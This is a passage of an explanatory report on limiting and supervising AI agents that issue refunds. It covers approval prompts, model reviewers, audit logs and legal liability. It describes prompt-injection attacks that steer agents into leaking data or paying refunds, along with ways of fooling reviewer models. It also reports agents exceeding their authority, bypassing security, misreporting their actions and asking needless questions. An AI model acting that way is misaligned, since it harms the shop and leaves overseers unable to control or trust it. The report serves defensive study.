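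The objection is weaker for refunds than for open-ended work. To sort out order 4417, the agent has to read the thread, compare the photograph with the courier's notes, and decide whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement. The agent needs freedom to do this, and the checker can ignore most of it. Only issuing the refund moves money, and there are few ways to do that. A coding agent is harder to limit because it may need commands that nobody could list in advance, so it makes more sense to restrict the machine and files it can use than to approve individual commands.

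The cost of tight limits may also be acceptable. Suppose the agent handles 100 ordinary requests a week and AGENTCAP's loss of 7.2 points applies to the shop. Staff would handle about 374 more requests a year, which would take 31 hours at five minutes each. That time would probably cost less than the £1,680 in wrong refunds that the shop could expect at GPT-6 Sol's failure rate. If strict limits stopped a fifth of the requests, as in the *aiAuthZ* test, staff would spend about 87 hours a year on them and the saving could disappear.

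A blocked call doesn't have to end the task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), agents got one chance to continue after a token with narrow permissions blocked a call. They chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of token, but the experiment didn't check whether they finished the task. *APPA* (2026) describes writing ways to recover from a block into the policy, such as getting authorisation from several people. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access first, then look for a plan that fits the permissions it has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

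Somebody or something has to answer that request. In ToolFence, a second language model reviews it and can grant the missing permission for the current task. On one benchmark with attacks, removing this reviewer reduced the share of tasks completed from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. But with the reviewer, the decision depends on a model's judgement again. Li and colleagues found that attackers who spread their instructions over several records could get it to approve overly broad permissions. For refunds, the shop could send the request to Ana instead.

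## Does asking a person to approve actions work?

When the checker sends an unusual refund to Ana, the agent pauses and she gets a short message with two buttons. The refund goes through only if she clicks Approve. This step is meant to involve someone who knows things the software doesn't, for example that the customer phoned this morning to say the parcel had turned up. It works only if Ana reads the message carefully, and the message may be one of hundreds.

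### Which actions need a person

By default, OpenAI's workspace agents use the "Always ask" setting for actions that write to an app. The builder can switch to "Never ask", for example if refund prompts become tiresome, or choose a custom setting for particular actions. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators decide which apps and actions are available and can restrict their inputs, while builders configure the approvals.

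OpenClaw, by contrast, runs commands without prompts by default, which it calls an intentional choice for a trusted operator. Operators can turn prompts on, but OpenClaw describes them as guardrails for the operator's own intent, not as a way to keep hostile users apart. The default is reasonable for one person at their own computer, who would only be approving their own requests. In a support channel, it means nobody reviews Ben's request before the agent acts on it.

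Slack Code falls in between. According to Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, it requires sign-off only for "high-stakes moves" such as pushing code to production, when the agent presents its work to an expert in the channel. Jeff Wang of Cognition told Nuñez that a person still has to approve every merge, but he suspects that merges may go through automatically within a year. Anthropic's product team already lets Claude Tag merge most of its code changes.

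Sorting actions into reads and writes is a crude way to choose which ones need approval, because relabelling a ticket and paying a supplier are both writes. Creating a scheduled job may look minor, but one approval covers every later run. In Pluto's tests, Claude set up a daily job without asking for approval at all.

### Who may approve, and what exactly

In a shared channel, the shop also has to decide who can approve actions. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that on Discord and Telegram, only listed approvers can decide on a request. On Slack, the operator can name approvers who receive requests by direct message, but a typed approval in the original chat follows the channel's ordinary rules. If those rules let Ben give the agent commands, he could apparently ask for the £80 and then approve it himself.

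Slack says it is an advantage that everyone in a code channel can sign off on the agent's output. *Slack Code* (Hernandez, 2026) is more specific, saying that anyone can comment but authorised teammates handle actions that need extra credentials. The shop needs that distinction for refunds. If Ben writes "Looks good" about a parcel, that is useful information, but the software shouldn't accept it as permission to pay a refund.

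Ana's approval also gives little protection if the agent can change the request afterwards. When approvals are on, OpenClaw guards against changes made after approval by tying each approval to the exact command, the folder it runs in and its environment settings. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and it refuses to run the command if it can't identify a single file. For a refund, the approval should cover one order, one amount and one payee. An unanswered request expires after 30 minutes, so if the nine o'clock refund job needed approval, it would fail whenever Ana was on holiday.

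### What the approver sees

An approval request can mislead even when it hasn't been altered. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the approval request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

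Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the participant saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
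| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts seems to have helped too, but the sample was too small to be sure. Even with the best prompt, people still approved about one in four harmful requests. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, the organised version did no better than the log.

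### Clicking through

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse something more substantial than a single command.

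Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers failed to refuse the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for approval prompts.

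Many people eventually turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

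### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose Ana gets 200 approval requests a day and one of them is harmful. If she approves them all without reading them, 99.5% of her decisions are correct, but she approves 250 harmful requests over 250 working days.

The next table applies the measured rates to her year. The automatic reviewer is the one Anthropic tested on the same dangerous commands it gave its human testers.

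| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped, out of 250 | Legitimate requests refused a day | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 34 | not reported | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, short description | 113 | 17 | 54 minutes |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, best prompt | 190 | 28 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 222 | about 1 | none |

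Ana's results would probably be closer to the first row than the third. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. If Ana stops 17% of harmful requests in her first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, she stops 8% overall, or 20 a year. If she read carefully, she would refuse 28 legitimate refunds a day and stop, on average, less than one harmful one. After a week in which nearly all their refusals were mistakes, most people would start clicking Approve.

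### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions that could do damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

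In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, a very small improvement for this kind of command.

Real cases are less clear-cut, and in an earlier test on 52 occasions when an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The reviewer also might not stop Ben, because it compares an action with what the user asked for, and Ben did ask for the refund.

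### What people expect to be asked about

Approval settings are guesses about which decisions users want an agent to make alone. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied those expectations through users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, from January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for "delegation failures", where an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected or wanted. They didn't count cases where the agent just couldn't solve the problem.

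The researchers listed the kinds of failure they found in 120 posts, then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for kinds they had missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that people also labeled, 95% of GPT-5.1's labels matched theirs, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures they did.

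| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress 15.4%, wasting resources 9.1%, stopping too early 4.5% |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction 13.0%, departing from the expected course 11.5%, planning badly 1.8%, not adapting to changes 0.5% |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | False accounts of its actions 10.3%, of its surroundings 3.2%, of its tools 3.1%, of its sources 0.8% |
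| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Widening the task 7.5%, not asking when it should 4.2%, bypassing security 1.3%, asking when it needn't 1.2%, leaving its role 0.8%, improper delegation to other agents 0.6% |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%, giving in to the user 1.4%, flattery or excessive apology 1.3%, overrating its own work 0.5% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
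| Meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose | 1.9% | A single category |

These figures show what people post about, mostly in coding communities, not how often agents fail. To get closer to a failure rate, the researchers showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. Each person judged five categories, so each category got only 14 to 17 answers. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Five of 17 had seen one bypass security, and one of 14 had seen one expose information. The ranking of categories in this survey bore no relation to their ranking on Reddit.

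The users evidently expected an agent to keep to the task and any agreed plan, ask before doing something hard to undo, do the rest without asking, and report truthfully. There were 276 posts about agents that failed to ask and 81 about needless questions, although the researchers had excluded general complaints that an agent was annoying. Survey participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security.

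They expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and failing to ask was among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice. For example, Ana can't object to a refund if the agent never tells her about it. False reports especially threaten approval, because an agent that misdescribes what it has done may also misdescribe what it plans to do next. Hossain and colleagues therefore took the facts in their best prompt from a separate record of the agent's actions.

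Mittal and colleagues recommend organising an agent's work by goal and letting the user step in when the terms of the task change, instead of asking the user to approve each action. This fits Anthropic's figures, in which people rejected plans far more often than single commands.

### When everyone can sign off

If any of the forty people in a channel can approve a change, each may assume someone else has checked it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured this diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. They studied only agents running on Claude models, with no human approvers, so their results can suggest what to try in a Slack channel but can't show that it would work.

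In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team of nine did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

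Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they found. Together, differences in testing, finding dangers and fixing them accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

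Naming one agent as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. This combination was also the most reliable on a second task, building a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points, so a team's behaviour on one task is a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

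The shop could try the same arrangement by making Ana the approver for refunds, with the power to stop the agent and a written rule about what to check. The agents' results suggest that asking everyone in the channel to watch refunds would be less effective.

### Irreversible acts and shifted blame

Many companies now want fewer approval prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that agents should ask a person to approve only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. An attacker could also cause this fatigue by getting an agent to send so many harmless requests that the person approves a harmful one without noticing.

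The case for asking only before irreversible acts is that people have limited attention. If Ana gets ten prompts a day, she can spend a minute on each. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make it clearer whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may just have been tired.

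A person can stop a harmful request only if it is among the ten they are asked to approve, and it is hard to tell which actions are irreversible when judging them one at a time. Sending report.csv to the auditor looked routine, and any one of five £100 refunds might be recoverable.

Sceptics can argue that approvals mostly shift blame. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions. A second group first wrote their own rules, and mostly chose "ask". They saw fewer prompts but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison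 isn't fully randomised.

In the second group, 148 actions that the task didn't call for went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them, so an audit log would show consent for about nine in ten. Participants reported a strong sense of control whichever system they used. Some of the approvals were probably genuine, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of those who decided on every action also let the agent read private messages.

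An employer can benefit from such a record even if the approvals stop nothing. When a bad refund comes to light, the log shows that Ana approved it, which shifts blame to her and away from whoever connected the refund tool and sent her 200 prompts a day. A court might not assign blame the same way.

The sceptics are largely right about asking for approval of every action, because people in the studies refused too rarely for the prompts to protect them. Their argument is weaker when there are only a few well-explained decisions, since people do refuse then. But Yan's second group and the testers who missed dangerous commands early in a session both suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. Ana also needs the facts behind the request, enough time to decide, and no reason to fear the consequences of saying no.

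The shop can test whether Ana's approval stops bad refunds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. The shop could add one fake refund request a week to Ana's queue, with no real payment behind it. If she approves most of them, a lower cap in the refund system would protect the shop better than another approval prompt.

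## Who answers for what the agent does?

A court looking into a bad refund would probably first ask whether the shop has to honour it, not who clicked Approve. It would then consider how the shop, its staff and the agent's maker share the loss. Courts have long experience with both questions because businesses have always had to act through other people.

### Authority that Ana has, seems to have, or gets afterwards

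In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. When Ana grants a refund at work, she is an agent in this sense, and the refund legally counts as the shop's. US law has three main grounds for holding a principal to what an agent did, and English law is similar.

Actual authority is what the principal has granted. The shop told Ana she may refund up to £100, so she has actual authority to make an £80 refund. Her actual authority also covers what she can reasonably believe the shop wants her to do, such as emailing the customer to say the money is on its way.

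Apparent authority is the authority an outsider could reasonably believe the principal had granted, judging by the principal's own conduct. If Ana uses the shop's support address to promise a customer £150, the customer cannot know about her limit. The shop probably has to pay, and can take the matter up with Ana afterwards. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she has the authority to agree to stock new products. Her word alone would not normally be enough, but the bar made her its manager, so the distributor has good reason to believe her.

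Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards. If Ben promises a refund without authority, and a manager who knows the facts lets it stand, the law treats the promise as if Ben had been authorised from the start. Ratification requires that knowledge, which is a problem when an AI agent pays refunds that nobody reviews.

### Why the software is not an agent in law

Only a human being or an organisation that the law recognises can be a principal or an agent. US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds the practical reason that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which a program can't owe. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its principal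 wants and no more, but much less about loyalty or the outsiders an agent deals with.

The E-SIGN Act, a US federal law from 2000, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cites the Act to show that a contract can bind a company even if software signed it. The Act requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, usually settles this by treating the actions of a person's software as that person's own.

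So if the shop's agent orders 500 boxes from an American supplier, the shop can't get out of the contract merely because nobody read the order. It may have other defences, for example that the supplier could see the quantity was a mistake. Even if Ana typed the request, she did so at work and on the shop's behalf, so the supplier would seek payment from the shop.

### A chatbot's promise about bereavement fares

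Air Canada tried to avoid this result for a chatbot and lost. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

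Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced fare within a week. After months of emails, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the linked page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, heard the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

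Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

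A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one was based on the operator's carelessness, so an operator that had tested its chatbot properly might have a better defence. Rivers also did not need to apply agency law, because he could treat the chatbot's answer like any other web page. Still, an operator that is held responsible for what its software writes will probably find it at least as hard to avoid responsibility for a payment the software makes from the operator's own account.

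### When the agent has already paid

Moffatt had to bring a claim because the airline held the money. When an agent can issue refunds, the customer already has the money and the shop has to try to recover it. A customer who planted an instruction to refund order 4418 can't claim to have believed that the shop agreed to it, so the shop would have a strong case, though few shops would go to court over £80. A customer who asked honestly and received £80 that the shop's internal rules did not allow is in a better position. The shop had put the agent in charge of refunds, and by analogy with apparent authority, a private rule should not count against a customer who didn't know about it.

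If the customer was owed the refund that Ben requests on order 4417, the shop has lost nothing, and a manager can ratify the payment by not reversing it. If the customer wasn't owed it, someone has to bear the loss, and at least four parties contributed to it. Shapira and colleagues raised the same problem about Ash, an agent that wiped its owner's email setup at a stranger's request.

Ben asked for the refund. If he knew the rule and used the agent to get around it, the shop can treat that as misconduct. But he may have thought he was reporting a broken parcel, and the agent gave him no sign that he was doing anything else.

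The administrator connected a refund account that pays anyone who asks. This was probably the decisive mistake, because a private channel for refunds or a check on the sender would have prevented the payment. The administrator may not have been careless, though, if the shop gave the job to whoever wrote the chatbot's prompt and never explained what the account could do.

The shop, as employer, chose to use the agent and benefits from it. It answers to customers and suppliers for both its staff and its software. It is also the only one of the four that could have changed everything that went wrong, from Ben's training to the cap in the refund system.

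The developer built the product and chose its defaults. Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to consider product liability, the contract between the parties, agency law and any statute that assigns responsibility. The shop's claim would be strongest if a control had not worked as described, for example if the shop had set a rule denying Ben the refund tool and the software ignored that rule. A claim against Anthropic or OpenClaw over the default behaviour would be much weaker, because both warn in their documentation that people who can message the agent share its access. Software contracts also commonly cap what the maker has to pay.

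The shop will absorb an £80 loss. Who is responsible matters more when a payroll file or a £5,000 invoice is involved, and it would be unfair to start by blaming the person who clicked Approve. Ana had a few seconds and a short description of the action, while the people who connected the account had as long as they liked.

### What the records can prove

Each of these judgements depends on knowing who asked for what, and the refund system's log gives a different answer under each access arrangement.

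| Arrangement | Whom the log names for the £80 refund | What the entry can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Act-as-user, with impersonation | Ana | Whether Ana or her agent issued it |
| Act-as-user, with delegation | Ana, with the agent as actor | Whether Ana chose this refund or the agent took it from an email |
| Agent identity | The agent's service account | Whether Ana, Ben or a scheduled job set it off |
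| Agent identity, with the requester recorded | The service account and Ben | Whether the order number came from Ben or from something the agent read |

An act-as-user log can make Ana appear responsible for what the agent did. The refund on order 4418 appears under her name, within her limit and during her working hours, so an investigator who knows nothing about injected instructions would reasonably conclude that she issued it. She would then have to show that she never asked for it, which she can do only if somebody kept the conversation.

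A log entry under a service account doesn't show which person made the request. With Claude Tag, for example, someone has to trace the entry back to a Slack thread. If the thread is gone, the organization may never find out who asked.

The remedy is to record more than an account name with each refund, including the requester's permanent identifier, the message, where the order number came from, and who approved the refund, if anyone, and what they saw. This would protect Ana as well as the shop. It would also make ratification possible, since a manager who sees only "refund, £80, succeeded" doesn't know enough to ratify the refund.

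Missing evidence weakened Air Canada's defence. The airline denied Moffatt's figures but never produced the bereavement fare it would have charged, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare and used the figure Moffatt had been given by phone. The airline also relied on its tariff terms without supplying them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A shop that deletes its transcripts could also lack evidence in a dispute, with the customer holding the only copy of what the agent wrote.

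### Whose permission counts in another company's service

The refund system belongs to the shop, which can give access to any software it chooses. Ana might also ask the agent to sign in to the courier's website with the shop's account and claim compensation for order 4417. The shop has agreed to this, but the courier hasn't, and may not know that a program is filling in its forms.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 defend the account holder's side, one more cautiously than the other. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. A platform would have to justify any restriction on agents as the least restrictive way to prevent a concrete harm. In return, agents would have to declare their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms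 would have to disclose how they treat agents.

Pattison and colleagues base their case partly on a contrast between agents and scrapers, the programs that copy websites in bulk. A scraper does what no human visitor could, mostly for the benefit of the company running it. An agent can keep to what its user could do by hand, and it might compare prices or challenge an unfair charge for people who could never afford a human assistant. Pattison and colleagues think the present rules, made with scrapers in mind, let platforms block agents and scrapers alike. Developers respond by disguising their agents, platforms build better detectors, and both sides waste a good deal of effort.

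Zhang and Xu model the same conflict as a bargaining problem. If the platform may shut agents out at will, users and agent makers hesitate to invest in tools that work with it, because once they have spent the money, the platform can demand a share or block access. Economists call this hold-up. If the user alone decides, hold-up is less of a problem, but the agent's maker spends too little on preventing harm to others, such as extra load on the platform, leaks of other people's data or weaker fraud detection, because it does not bear all of that harm itself.

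They propose "certified delegation" as a compromise. An agent that passes checks on authorisation, revocability, audit records, request rates, data use and security gets protected access, and the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform can still shut out an agent that fails. In their simulations, this loses less value than either extreme, though the numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real dispute. They also expect the best rule to vary. The user's choice should weigh more where the agent's skill creates most of the value, and the platform's where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network.

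A platform can reply that having an account doesn't entitle the holder to use it by any means. The courier gave the shop a login on certain terms, and if those terms require a human user, the shop had no permission to pass on to an agent. This fairly describes how contracts work now, but it is a less convincing reason to keep them that way, because a platform can use the same clause to protect a payment system or just its own advertising. Certification would help to distinguish these motives if someone other than the platform runs the test.

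### Amazon and the Comet browser

Amazon and Perplexity have been in dispute over this since 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in Assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sent to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf on 31 October, Kaba (2025) accused the company of refusing to operate transparently and of using agents to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

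On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, and on Amazon's letter telling Perplexity to stop. In her view, the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

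The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions on where to go next. Only the Comet browser, on the user's own machine, contacts Amazon. The judges therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store.

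They also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers who use agents into criminals. They were unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price.

This is a narrow victory for users' permission. The judges decided who was accessing Amazon's site, but not whether a customer may use an agent there. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the Assistant does, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might bring claims against them if they are the ones accessing the site.

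The ruling may also give less protection to agents in messaging channels than to Comet. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that developers face a greater risk if their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay. OpenClaw running on the shop's own machine resembles Comet in this respect, although it may operate with much less supervision. Claude Tag runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and sends its requests to other companies from there. If it filed the claim on the courier's site, the courier could argue that Anthropic had entered its system. The courts in this case haven't ruled on that arrangement.

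On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its August decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted, and now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The August decision concerned only a temporary order, so new facts about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

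### A popup for Meta's shoppers

On 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

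According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, copies account data, and bypasses the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had already stated that Muse can use passwords and payment methods kept in secure storage but can't see them.

The complaint about identification is the strongest, and Pattison and colleagues would agree with it, since they want agents to declare themselves. An honest label is easy for a developer to add and lets a platform trace a fraudulent order. The complaint about recommendations is a much weaker reason to overrule a customer, who may have sent an agent to avoid them. Labeling alone would not have settled this dispute, because Amazon also wants the right to refuse agents that identify themselves.

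For the claim on order 4417, the shop would be wise to read the courier's terms before Ana connects the account, and to use an interface meant for software if the courier offers one. The shop is the one that agreed to those terms, and if they forbid automated use, the courier can close its account without suing anyone.
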